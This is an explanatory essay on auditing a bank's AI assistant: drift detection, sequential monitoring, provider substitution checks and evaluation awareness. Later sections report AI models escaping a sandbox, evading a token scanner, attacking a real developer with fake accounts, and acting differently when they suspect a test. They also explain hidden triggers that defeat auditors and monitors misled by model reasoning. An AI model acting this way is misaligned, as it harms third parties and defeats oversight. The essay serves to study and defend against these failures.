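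OpenAI treats adversarial audits as one of three sources of evidence, alongside fixed tests and observation of real use, because each misses things that the others catch. This addresses the objection to treating red-teaming as a cure-all, but not yet the one about disclosure, since OpenAI has described its findings only in general terms and says it plans to share more.

The charge would be fair if the bank announced only that two weeks of red-teaming had found no leaks. Readers would need to know which version the team tested, whether it had the account tool, how many hours the testers worked, and how many requests they sent. Readers would also need evidence that the team could have found a leak, which the bank can get by secretly giving the team a copy of the assistant with the identity rule deleted. If the testers find no leaks in that copy either, their failure to find any in the real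 assistant is very weak evidence that it has none.

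## Auditing again after release as models and usage change

Repeating a full audit every week would cost the bank too much, but waiting a year could leave customers using a changed, unaudited assistant for months. The auditor needs cheap, continuous checks that show when a new audit is worth the cost.

### Is it still the same system?

The simplest check needs no statistics. On the day of the audit, the bank saves a copy of everything it controls, including the system prompt, tool definitions, filter settings and the name of the model it requests. A program compares the live settings with this copy every night. If an engineer deletes the rule about identity checks, the bank finds out the next morning and knows which audit results to distrust.

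The provider's model is harder to check because it can change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. Some providers return the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens (words or pieces of words) along with an answer. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back and recorded these numbers. The numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider processes many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore compared the averages from two sets of requests, then shuffled the requests between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produced as large a difference. In tests on small open models, this method detected changes as slight as a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly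 checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer answers.

The researchers also tracked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four the researchers asked, two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so the true number is uncertain.

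*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that only 23% of the accessible endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. To detect changes in the rest, it uses prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can then visibly shift which token it outputs.

An alert from either method doesn't mean the assistant now breaks more norms, since new hardware can set one off as easily as a new model can. Chauvin and colleagues recommend their check as a trigger for a fuller investigation.

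### Testing whether behaviour has shifted

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test for a change in one chosen behaviour. The auditor starts with an evidence score W of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Send the same prompt to the old model and the new one.
2. Score both answers from 0 to 1 for the behaviour, for example with a toxicity classifier.
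3. Convert each score into a number between −½ and ½ with a small neural network, φ, which has trained only on earlier rounds.
4. Multiply W by (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε, where ε is the size of change the auditor will tolerate.
5. If W reaches 1/α, conclude that the behaviour has changed. Otherwise train φ on the new pair of scores and go on to the next prompt.

Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, so an α of 5% sets the threshold at 20. The method works like a series of bets. If the behaviour has changed by no more than ε, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that W ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the auditor keeps testing. If the change is larger than ε and the network learns well enough, the test eventually detects it.

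Suppose the bank tolerates no change, and φ gives 0.3 to a proper answer and −0.3 to a violation. W is multiplied by 1.6 when only the new model breaks the norm on a prompt, and by 0.4 when only the old model does. If both models break the norm or neither does, W does not change. Seven prompts on which only the new model breaks the norm, and none on which only the old model does, would bring W to about 27 and raise the alarm.

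Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. Their test, which compares a model with its original version, used up to 2,000 prompts and detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama on unrelated tasks. The most toxic version had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version tuned to refuse less. An auditor should therefore also retest norms that an update was not meant to affect.

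The test needs a reliable scorer, and it can miss a change that appears only on rare inputs, such as a hidden trigger phrase. Toxic answers were fairly common on the prompts in these experiments. To test for a rare violation, the bank would need requests that come close to breaking the norm, as in a matched comparison. The test also needs the old model's answers, and the provider may retire that model, so the bank should record several thousand answers on the day of the audit.

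A dishonest vendor could serve a well-behaved model to the auditor and a different one to everyone else. An earlier workshop paper with the same title, by Richter, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), suggests that a regulator pose as an ordinary customer and test continuously, so the vendor can't tell when to switch.

### Does the provider serve the model it claims?

A provider or reseller could save money by serving a cheaper model under the name of a more expensive one. Most tests for this compare the service's answers with those of the claimed model in one standard configuration. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these tests often flag honest providers, because a provider may legitimately add a system prompt, change the sampling settings or switch off the model's reasoning.

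In one study, researchers ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B as a programming agent in nine authorized configurations. Comparing it only with the default configuration led to a false accusation in 68.6% of audits of an honest provider. Comparing it with all nine reduced this to 1.4%. Quadrupling the number of tasks raised the one-configuration test's average false-accusation rate from 23.7% to 37.0% across six test settings, because a larger sample makes a real but permitted difference easier to detect. Accepting larger differences didn't solve the problem, because three altered versions of the model behaved more like the default than some authorized configurations did. A tolerance wide enough to clear the honest provider also let all three through.

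CertClaim instead begins with a list of authorized configurations. The auditor runs the claimed model in each, gives the suspect service the same kinds of task and compares several types of evidence, such as the order of the agent's steps and its answers to separate probes. The auditor rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. In 18 settings covering eight claimed models, the method kept false accusations within the 5% limit. At a threshold allowing 1% false accusations, it caught 97% of the substitutes on average. It had the most trouble detecting a model blended with a small share of its predecessor.

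For closed models, the auditor has to learn how the genuine model behaves from its maker's own service. The method can therefore detect a reseller that isn't serving the genuine model, but a bank that rents directly from the maker would be comparing the maker's service with itself. Passing the test also doesn't show that the bank's assistant follows the norms set for it. The provider may be entitled to switch off the model's reasoning, but doing so could still make the assistant give more investment advice.

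*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check the provider directly, but the provider has to cooperate. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint, to the model it claims to serve, and it also commits to a small record of each answer's computation. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, then reveals that they were an audit and demands proof that the recorded numbers are close to what the committed model would have produced. Proving an answer takes hundreds of times as long as generating it, but the provider has to do this for very few answers.

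Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches only 1% of the cheated ones. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and the number needed for a 95% chance of catching it at least once is

N = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000.

The rule of three applies again because a provider's 0.1% chance of exposure per request is mathematically the same as an assistant's 0.1% violation rate. The figure assumes that the check never flags an honest answer. To allow for errors, Guo and colleagues propose checking 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the provider only if four or more are flagged. An honest provider would then almost never fail. A cheating one would fail on only about 35% of days, but the chance of catching it within a week is about 95%.

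### Looking at the results repeatedly

After release, the bank will check its violation count every week or every day, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. As with the 20 harmless changes, 20 independent checks at a 5% error level give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so a bank that tested a fresh sample each week would probably have one within five months. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that a p-value assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and checking early violates that assumption.

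*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the general remedy, which also underlies Richter and colleagues' test. The auditor multiplies measures of evidence that each average at most 1 if nothing has got worse, and raises the alarm when the product reaches 1/α. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α, however often the auditor checks.

Suppose the audit found a violation rate of 0.1% and the bank wants to know if it rises to 0.5%. For each new conversation, the auditor multiplies the evidence by its probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

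- a violation: 0.005 / 0.001 = 5
- a clean conversation: 0.995 / 0.999 ≈ 0.996

If the rate is still 0.1%, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 0.996 = 1, as the method requires. If the rate is lower, the average is below 1, so the guarantee still holds. The evidence starts at 1, and the alarm goes off at 20.

After 1,000 conversations with one violation, as expected at the old rate, the evidence is 5 × 0.996⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.09. With five violations it is 5⁵ × 0.996⁹⁹⁵, or about 58, well past the threshold. The alarm can come sooner if a third violation arrives within about the first 460 conversations, or a fourth within about the first 860. If the rate is 0.5% from the start, the alarm comes after somewhere between 740 and 1,140 conversations on average.

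The test takes much longer to detect a rise that comes late. After 10,000 conversations at the old rate, the evidence has typically shrunk to less than a billionth, and it would take roughly 7,000 conversations at the new rate to recover. The bank can avoid this by resetting the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1, an idea E. S. Page introduced in 1954. With a threshold of 100,000, the guarantee becomes that false alarms come at least 100,000 conversations apart on average, and the bank would notice a rise to 0.5% after about 3,000 conversations.

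In the version without resets, a bank that monitors several norms can average their evidence scores and keep the threshold at 20, because an average of valid scores is valid even when the scores are related.

The guarantee depends on the starting rate. If the audit found three violations in 3,000 conversations, the true rate could be nearly 0.3%, and a test that assumes 0.1% might raise an alarm about an assistant that hasn't changed. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that, on real streams of forecasts, detectors of this family raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried, because the data didn't meet the method's assumptions. The paper recommends running the monitor on data known to be clean and counting the alarms. In its experiments, the automatic response to alarms caused the damage, so the bank should have a person investigate before anything is rolled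 back.

### Has the assistant changed, or the judge?

The judge is usually also a model run by an outside provider, who can change it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regrade, at regular intervals, one of a fixed set of *anchors*, which are answers that people have already graded. The assistant can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones changes, the judge has changed. Li runs one sequential test on the live conversations and another on the anchors. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the live test does, or within a set number of conversations afterwards, the auditor attributes the change to the judge.

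Li tried this on two real changes. When a newer Gemini model replaced the old judge, the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, and the method never attributed it to the assistant. After a switch to a stricter grading prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Running an ordinary significance test on the latest results after every new grade, a common practice, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

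If both the judge and the assistant change at once, Li's rule identifies the judge as the cause. So the bank should repair or replace the judge and regrade the recent conversations before concluding that the assistant is fine.

### Sampling live conversations

The evidence has to come from a random sample of live conversations, which also lets the bank check the forecasts it made by replaying old conversations. Li's monitor has a cheap judge grade every answer and an expensive judge grade a random share to correct the cheap one's errors. In one version, the share grows as evidence of a problem builds up, and the guarantee still holds because the share depends only on past evidence. In a test with an artificial drop in quality, the monitor found the problem at 21% to 43% of the cost of having the expensive judge grade everything.

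Li also found that pooling all conversations can hide a problem. When a mild drop in quality affected only one topic, a single test over all topics never detected it, even with the expensive judge grading 30% of the answers, but separate tests for each topic did. For the bank, this means tracking Spanish questions about investing separately from English questions about lost cards, though each group then needs a higher alarm threshold.

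The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. The bank could therefore run the judge inside its own systems, store only the verdict, the language and the topic, and delete the text after a few weeks. The sequential test would work as before, but the bank could no longer regrade old conversations with a better judge or against a revised clause. It could keep a small sample for longer with customers' consent, though the customers who agree may not be typical. The anchors have to last for years, so invented conversations are safer.

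### Complaints and incidents

Customer complaints reveal some violations that no judge was looking for, but their number is a poor estimate of the violation rate. Someone who sees a stranger's balance will probably call the bank, but someone who receives improper investment advice may be grateful for it. Complaints also rise with the number of users and after news stories. Individual complaints are still useful, because once a person has confirmed a violation from the transcript, the auditor can treat it like a failure found by red-teaming and estimate how common its category is.

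Since August 2026, people in the EU have also been able to report suspected violations of the AI Act to regulators. The AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most others, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A complaint about the bank's assistant would therefore go to a national authority. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) says that complaints to the AI Office require a name and contact details, while employees and contractors can report anonymously through a separate tool. A third channel lets companies that build on another firm's model, such as the bank, complain about that firm. The complaints tool doesn't cover breaches of other EU laws, so a complaint about a leaked balance would usually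 go to the data protection authority.

Incidents can also show that the tests are out of date. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave a limited group of staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but its benchmark called for submissions on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then published its work on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran.

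OpenAI's tests before deployment caught neither behaviour. They were designed for shorter tasks, and controls that approve one action at a time can miss a series of steps that each look harmless but together produce a forbidden result. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

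OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It is unclear how far the risk fell, because OpenAI gives no counts and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. But OpenAI could spot the failures and withdraw access because it had released the model to only a limited group of staff and was monitoring their sessions. The bank could likewise give a new version to 1% of its customers and keep the old version ready to return. Even with a small release, information can spread before the company acts. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but several other participants in the benchmark had already seen it and used its method in their own entries.

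### When to run a new audit

The bank should decide before release which events call for new tests, because afterwards there will be pressure to explain an alarm away.

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| The bank edits the system prompt or a filter | Matched pairs on the norms the edit could affect, before release |
| The bank adds a tool or gives one more power | A new audit of the whole system, including red-teaming |
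| The provider announces a new model, or a check detects a change | A replay of recent conversations and a behavioural-shift test |
| A group of customers outgrows the share assumed in the audit | A larger sample from that group |
| The sequential test raises an alarm | The judge on the anchors, then a human review of the flagged conversations |
| A person confirms a serious violation | A log search for the same category, and a pause if the harm could recur |
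| A year passes without any of these | A fresh random sample and new red-teaming |

The last row covers changes that every other check has missed.

### What access outside auditors have at the end of 2026

The EU has the broadest powers on paper. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies what the European Commission may request when it evaluates a general-purpose model, including the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that would track the tests, which makes it harder for the provider to treat the evaluators differently. It can appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they have had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. It can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic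 risks change significantly.

The AI Act allows these evaluations to check a provider's compliance when the information it has supplied is insufficient, and to investigate systemic risks across the EU, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. These rules give no access to researchers the Commission hasn't appointed. In June, the Commission published a *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop planned for mid-July and was still seeking views on how independent and qualified providers' outside evaluators should be. In late August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, which covered outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

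Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits of the largest AI developers from 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that auditors will check whether developers follow their own published plans for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause mass casualties. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the law during later negotiations. An Illinois audit won't examine whether a bank's assistant leaks balances, so the bank's auditor depends on the bank's own logs and on what its contract with the provider allows.

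## Models that recognise tests, and the limits of judging from outputs

Suppose every account in the bank's test system has a number beginning with 000, and two candidate versions of the assistant both guard those accounts perfectly. The first version is just as careful with real customers' accounts, but the second gives out the details of any account whose number doesn't begin with 000. Both versions give the same answers throughout the audit, so grading more conversations about the test accounts won't help the auditor tell them apart.

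### Identical evidence, opposite decisions

Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, calculate how often an auditor in this position must be wrong. The auditor's rule takes the audit record and returns one of three decisions: deploy, hold back or abstain. Call the chances of these decisions p, q and r. The rule may involve some randomness, but because both versions produce the same record, p, q and r are the same for both. Deploying is a mistake if the version is harmful, and holding back is a mistake if it is safe, so the two error rates are p and q. They add up to 1 − r, which means that the larger one is at least

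(1 − r) / 2.

An auditor who abstains 20% of the time will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time about one of the two versions. An auditor who approves everything does worse, because they always approve the harmful version. Both error rates can be below 50% only if the auditor sometimes abstains.

Behera and Payal note that the argument is standard in statistics. They add a benchmark of 272 pairs of simulated deployments. The two deployments in each pair have the same audit record over 50 rounds of updates but opposite outcomes later. In some pairs an agent changes which groups of users have access to a service, and in others it replaces a schedule or changes how groups share a server. Nine decision rules, including some designed for continuous testing, necessarily made the same decisions for both deployments in every pair, because all 13,600 records matched exactly. The benchmark doesn't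 show how often real updates come with such misleading records.

Outcomes after deployment can supply the missing information. Behera and Payal's monitor records whether harm occurred to users in each group and puts a range around each group's harm rate. The margin on either side is

√(log(2/a) / 2n), where a = α / (G · n · (n + 1)).

Here n is the number of outcomes observed in the group, G is the number of groups and α is the accepted chance of error. The formula for a keeps the ranges valid however often the auditor looks at the results. The monitor approves the update if every group's range lies at or below the limit, rejects it if any group's range lies above the limit, and otherwise reports the result as undecided.

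With 20,000 attempted observations per simulated deployment, the monitor made the right decision for all 272 safe and all 272 harmful deployments. A second, harder experiment used a harm limit of 15%, margins of 2.5, 5 or 10 points around that limit, and an affected group that made up 2%, 10% or 50% of users. The monitor received either all the outcomes or half of them. Within 20,000 observations, it reliably separated safe from harmful deployments in only four of the 18 combinations. A group that makes up 2% of users contributes only about 400 outcomes in 20,000 observations.

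The bank's limits are much lower than 15%, so it would need far more data. If it tracked English and Spanish speakers with α at 5%, 150 clean Spanish conversations would give an upper bound of about 22%, compared with 2.4% from the one-time calculation on the same sample. Bringing the bound below 0.5% would take about 620,000 clean Spanish conversations. The sequential test described earlier can detect a rise to 0.5% after about 1,000 conversations, but it can't show that the rate is low. The monitor also assumes that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm, so the bank couldn't rely on complaints, which would leave out most improper investment advice.

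### Rare in testing, common in use

Two versions that agree on everything in the audit are an extreme case. Srivastava's theorems cover dangerous inputs, called triggers, that do turn up in testing but only rarely. Let ε be the share of triggers in testing and δ their share in use. L is the difference between the violation rate on triggers and the rate on other inputs. If the auditor grades m random inputs from the test population, then for any method of estimating the violation rate in use, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

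(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose triggers make up one in a million inputs in testing and 30% in use. Suppose also that the model breaks the norm on every trigger and on nothing else, so L is 1. With 10,000 samples, the expected error is at least about 7.4 percentage points (0.075 × 0.99). With 100,000 samples, it is still at least about 6.8 points.

The proof compares a model that never breaks the norm, so its true rate is 0%, with one that breaks it on every trigger, so its true rate is 30%. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no triggers, in which case the two models give the same answers and the auditor can only guess between them. The guess is wrong about half the time, and an estimate on the wrong side of 15% is off by at least 15 points, so the average error is at least about 7.4 points. The actual minimum is nearly twice as high, because when the answers are the same, an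 estimate of x% is off by x points for the first model and 30 − x points for the second, which averages 15 points for any x between 0 and 30.

By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger. Srivastava assumes that the samples are independent, that the auditor sees only outputs and has no access to the inputs that arrive in use, and that the safe and unsafe models behave identically on everything except triggers, where their answers never overlap. A weaker version of the theorem relaxes the last condition. The theorem describes the worst case, so it proves that some possible model would defeat the auditor, not that any existing model would.

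An auditor can avoid most of the problem by replaying a random sample of recent customer conversations, since triggers should be as common in the sample as in use. But the replay has to preserve the triggers. If the bank replaces account numbers with fictional ones beginning with 000 to protect customers' privacy, it removes the trigger in the example above.

### Why the adaptive result needs cryptography

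An auditor can also choose each question based on the earlier answers. Srivastava proves a much smaller minimum error for this case, (εL / 4) · (1 − mε). With the same figures, it is about 0.000025 percentage points, which is too small to matter to an auditor.

The bound is so small because the proof uses a random function to scatter the triggers over all possible inputs. Each question therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of being a trigger, however the auditor chooses it. But on average, only one in a million customer messages would be a trigger too. For triggers to make up 30% of real use, something has to steer real traffic towards them, and the auditor must be unable to do the same.

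The trigger for a model's unsafe behaviour can be hidden with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key could make every input in deployment a trigger. An auditor without the key could not distinguish the unsafe model from a safe one more than negligibly better than by guessing, in any practical amount of computing time. This result assumes that such functions exist, as public-key cryptography does.

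The account numbers that begin with 000 are a weak trigger because, once the auditor notices them, the bank can create test accounts with ordinary numbers. A digital signature on every live request would be a strong trigger because a test system without the bank's key couldn't reproduce it. The auditor would then have to run some tests inside the live system.

### How often models recognize tests

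Both theorems apply if a model's behaviour depends on a condition that never occurs in the tests, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. For example, the model might behave differently when it sees no sign of a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this.

Two figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026, show how often models now suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives Anthropic's own figure as 43%. The same measure gave 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35%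 for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

The 96% and 43% figures measure different things. For Anthropic's 43%, an investigator model with tools for reading the tested model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. A transcript in which the model only considers whether it is being tested could therefore count towards a figure like the 96% but not towards the 43%. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of test. In replays of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never mentioned an alignment test.

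OpenAI also finds that newer models recognise tests more often. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company says that more capable models are quicker to notice inconsistent tool results, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even a replay of real conversations can be recognisable as a test if the simulated tools contradict one another.

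### What recognition does to behaviour

cheema's criticism is that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect of evaluation awareness, neither its direction nor its size. The 43% figure counts transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice, but it leaves open whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

Suppose an audit found violations in 2% of transcripts, all among the 57% where awareness of being tested did not influence the model. If the model would have violated norms at the same rate in the other 43% without that awareness, the rate in real use would be 2% / 0.57, or about 3.5%. If we don't know how it would have behaved in those transcripts, the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 45%.

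In a November 2026 OpenAI study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Infobae reports that every model succeeded less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

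Hsu and Arnesen think the important factor was the model's guess about what the test measured. When the model correctly identified the purpose in its reasoning, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it named the opposite purpose, resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. A model that expects such a trap has a reason to ignore a warning it finds in a file. However, the guesses were not randomly assigned, so the scenarios that led to the wrong guess may also have been harder. The researchers caution that their matching of tests to real sessions is approximate and that six models are a small sample.

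In UK AISI's tests on hacking tasks, by contrast, models that suspected they were in an alignment evaluation generally held back from attacking outsiders. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is, so a bank can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin to every result.

### Real targets treated as simulated

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated company networks. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had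 deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. He refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. At one point the model concluded in its reasoning that the code-hosting site GitHub was more likely "genuinely real", but it went on to treat the people it was attacking as part of the exercise.

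On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents from its own tests, and it found a fourth in August. Together they involved seven runs by four models. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the task. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the transcript from earlier points.

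These tests combined signs of a simulation with signs of the real world, and the systems the model was supposed to attack contained no solution. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise like this, so its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. In the theorem's terms, the earlier tests didn't include the trigger. The theorem's other assumptions don't quite fit, because Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in those tests. The evidence therefore differed from what a safe model would produce, but it suggested a less serious problem than the one that occurred.

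The bank could face a milder version of this mistake. The assistant might take a real customer called Anna Test, with a balance of exactly £1,000, for a fictional example. If it skipped her identity check for that reason, anyone using her phone could learn her balance.

### Telling the model that the target is real

Anthropic initially explained its incidents as operational failures because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said. To find out whether the stated belief caused the behaviour, researchers replayed the transcripts and changed the evidence.

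Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, software periodically summarises a model's earlier work, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue. A second model simulated all the tool results, so nothing reached the real internet.

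With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sampled run. After about four additions, it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, exact 95% interval about 2.5% to 31%). The prohibition evidently had a much larger effect than the evidence about the victim.

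Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between words and actions was clear in three models. An auditor who asks the bank's assistant whether it would reveal a balance to a stranger is therefore testing what it says it would do, which may not match what it does during a long conversation.

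Anthropic's replays produced similar results. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In its study of the package incident, Anthropic found that clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the transcript contained hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

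Both organizations conclude that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. One of Anthropic's experiments is good evidence for this. Separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool results from the incident one at a time, without being given the task, and were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

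Biased reasoning can also mislead a judge. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 package incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The bank's judge could grade each conversation twice, once with the model's reasoning and once with only the messages and the tool-call log, and a person could review the cases where the verdicts differ.

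### The same score for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises, measuring how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
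| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to be difficult. An auditor who saw only the scores would have rated the two models equally safe. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's disposition might not give up, and the rates for OpenAI's models rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

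In 89% of runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% in the table may overstate what it would do to real people. Opus 5.5 and other recent Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer models' low rates may therefore understate what they would do in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better training and how much from better recognition of tests.

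Anthropic built its own simulated exercise from these incidents, in which Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% in the table. The two studies used different scenarios and definitions of harm, so their results could both be correct, but the gap is far too large to use either as an estimate of how often these models would take harmful actions outside a test. UK AISI advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, since models sometimes say that in real use too.

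### Making tests more realistic

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI has built an extension of Petri that simulates realistic deployment environments, and replays of real conversations are closer to ordinary use than tests written from scratch. The improvement may not last, because each generation of models notices flaws that the previous one missed. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be informative.

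Test designers can also make a test seem real by inventing evidence. In one simulated exercise, Mythos 5 reasoned that it must be connected to the real GitHub because no test could have a valid security certificate for the site, but the tool results were simulated too. A model that reads only text can't verify a signature except through its tools, so someone who controls the tools can fake even strong evidence that the setting is real. This helps the auditor, as long as the model doesn't find a contradiction elsewhere.

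More realistic tests can cause real damage. UK AISI's July exercise was realistic partly because it had a real internet connection, which the model also used to reach its victims. The bank could test more safely by having testers contact the live assistant as ordinary customers, using the accounts of employees who agree to it. Such a test would include any signature or setting that exists only in the live system. It couldn't include a tool that moves money unless the bank capped the amounts, and a few hundred conversations would reveal only fairly common violations.

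### Looking inside the model

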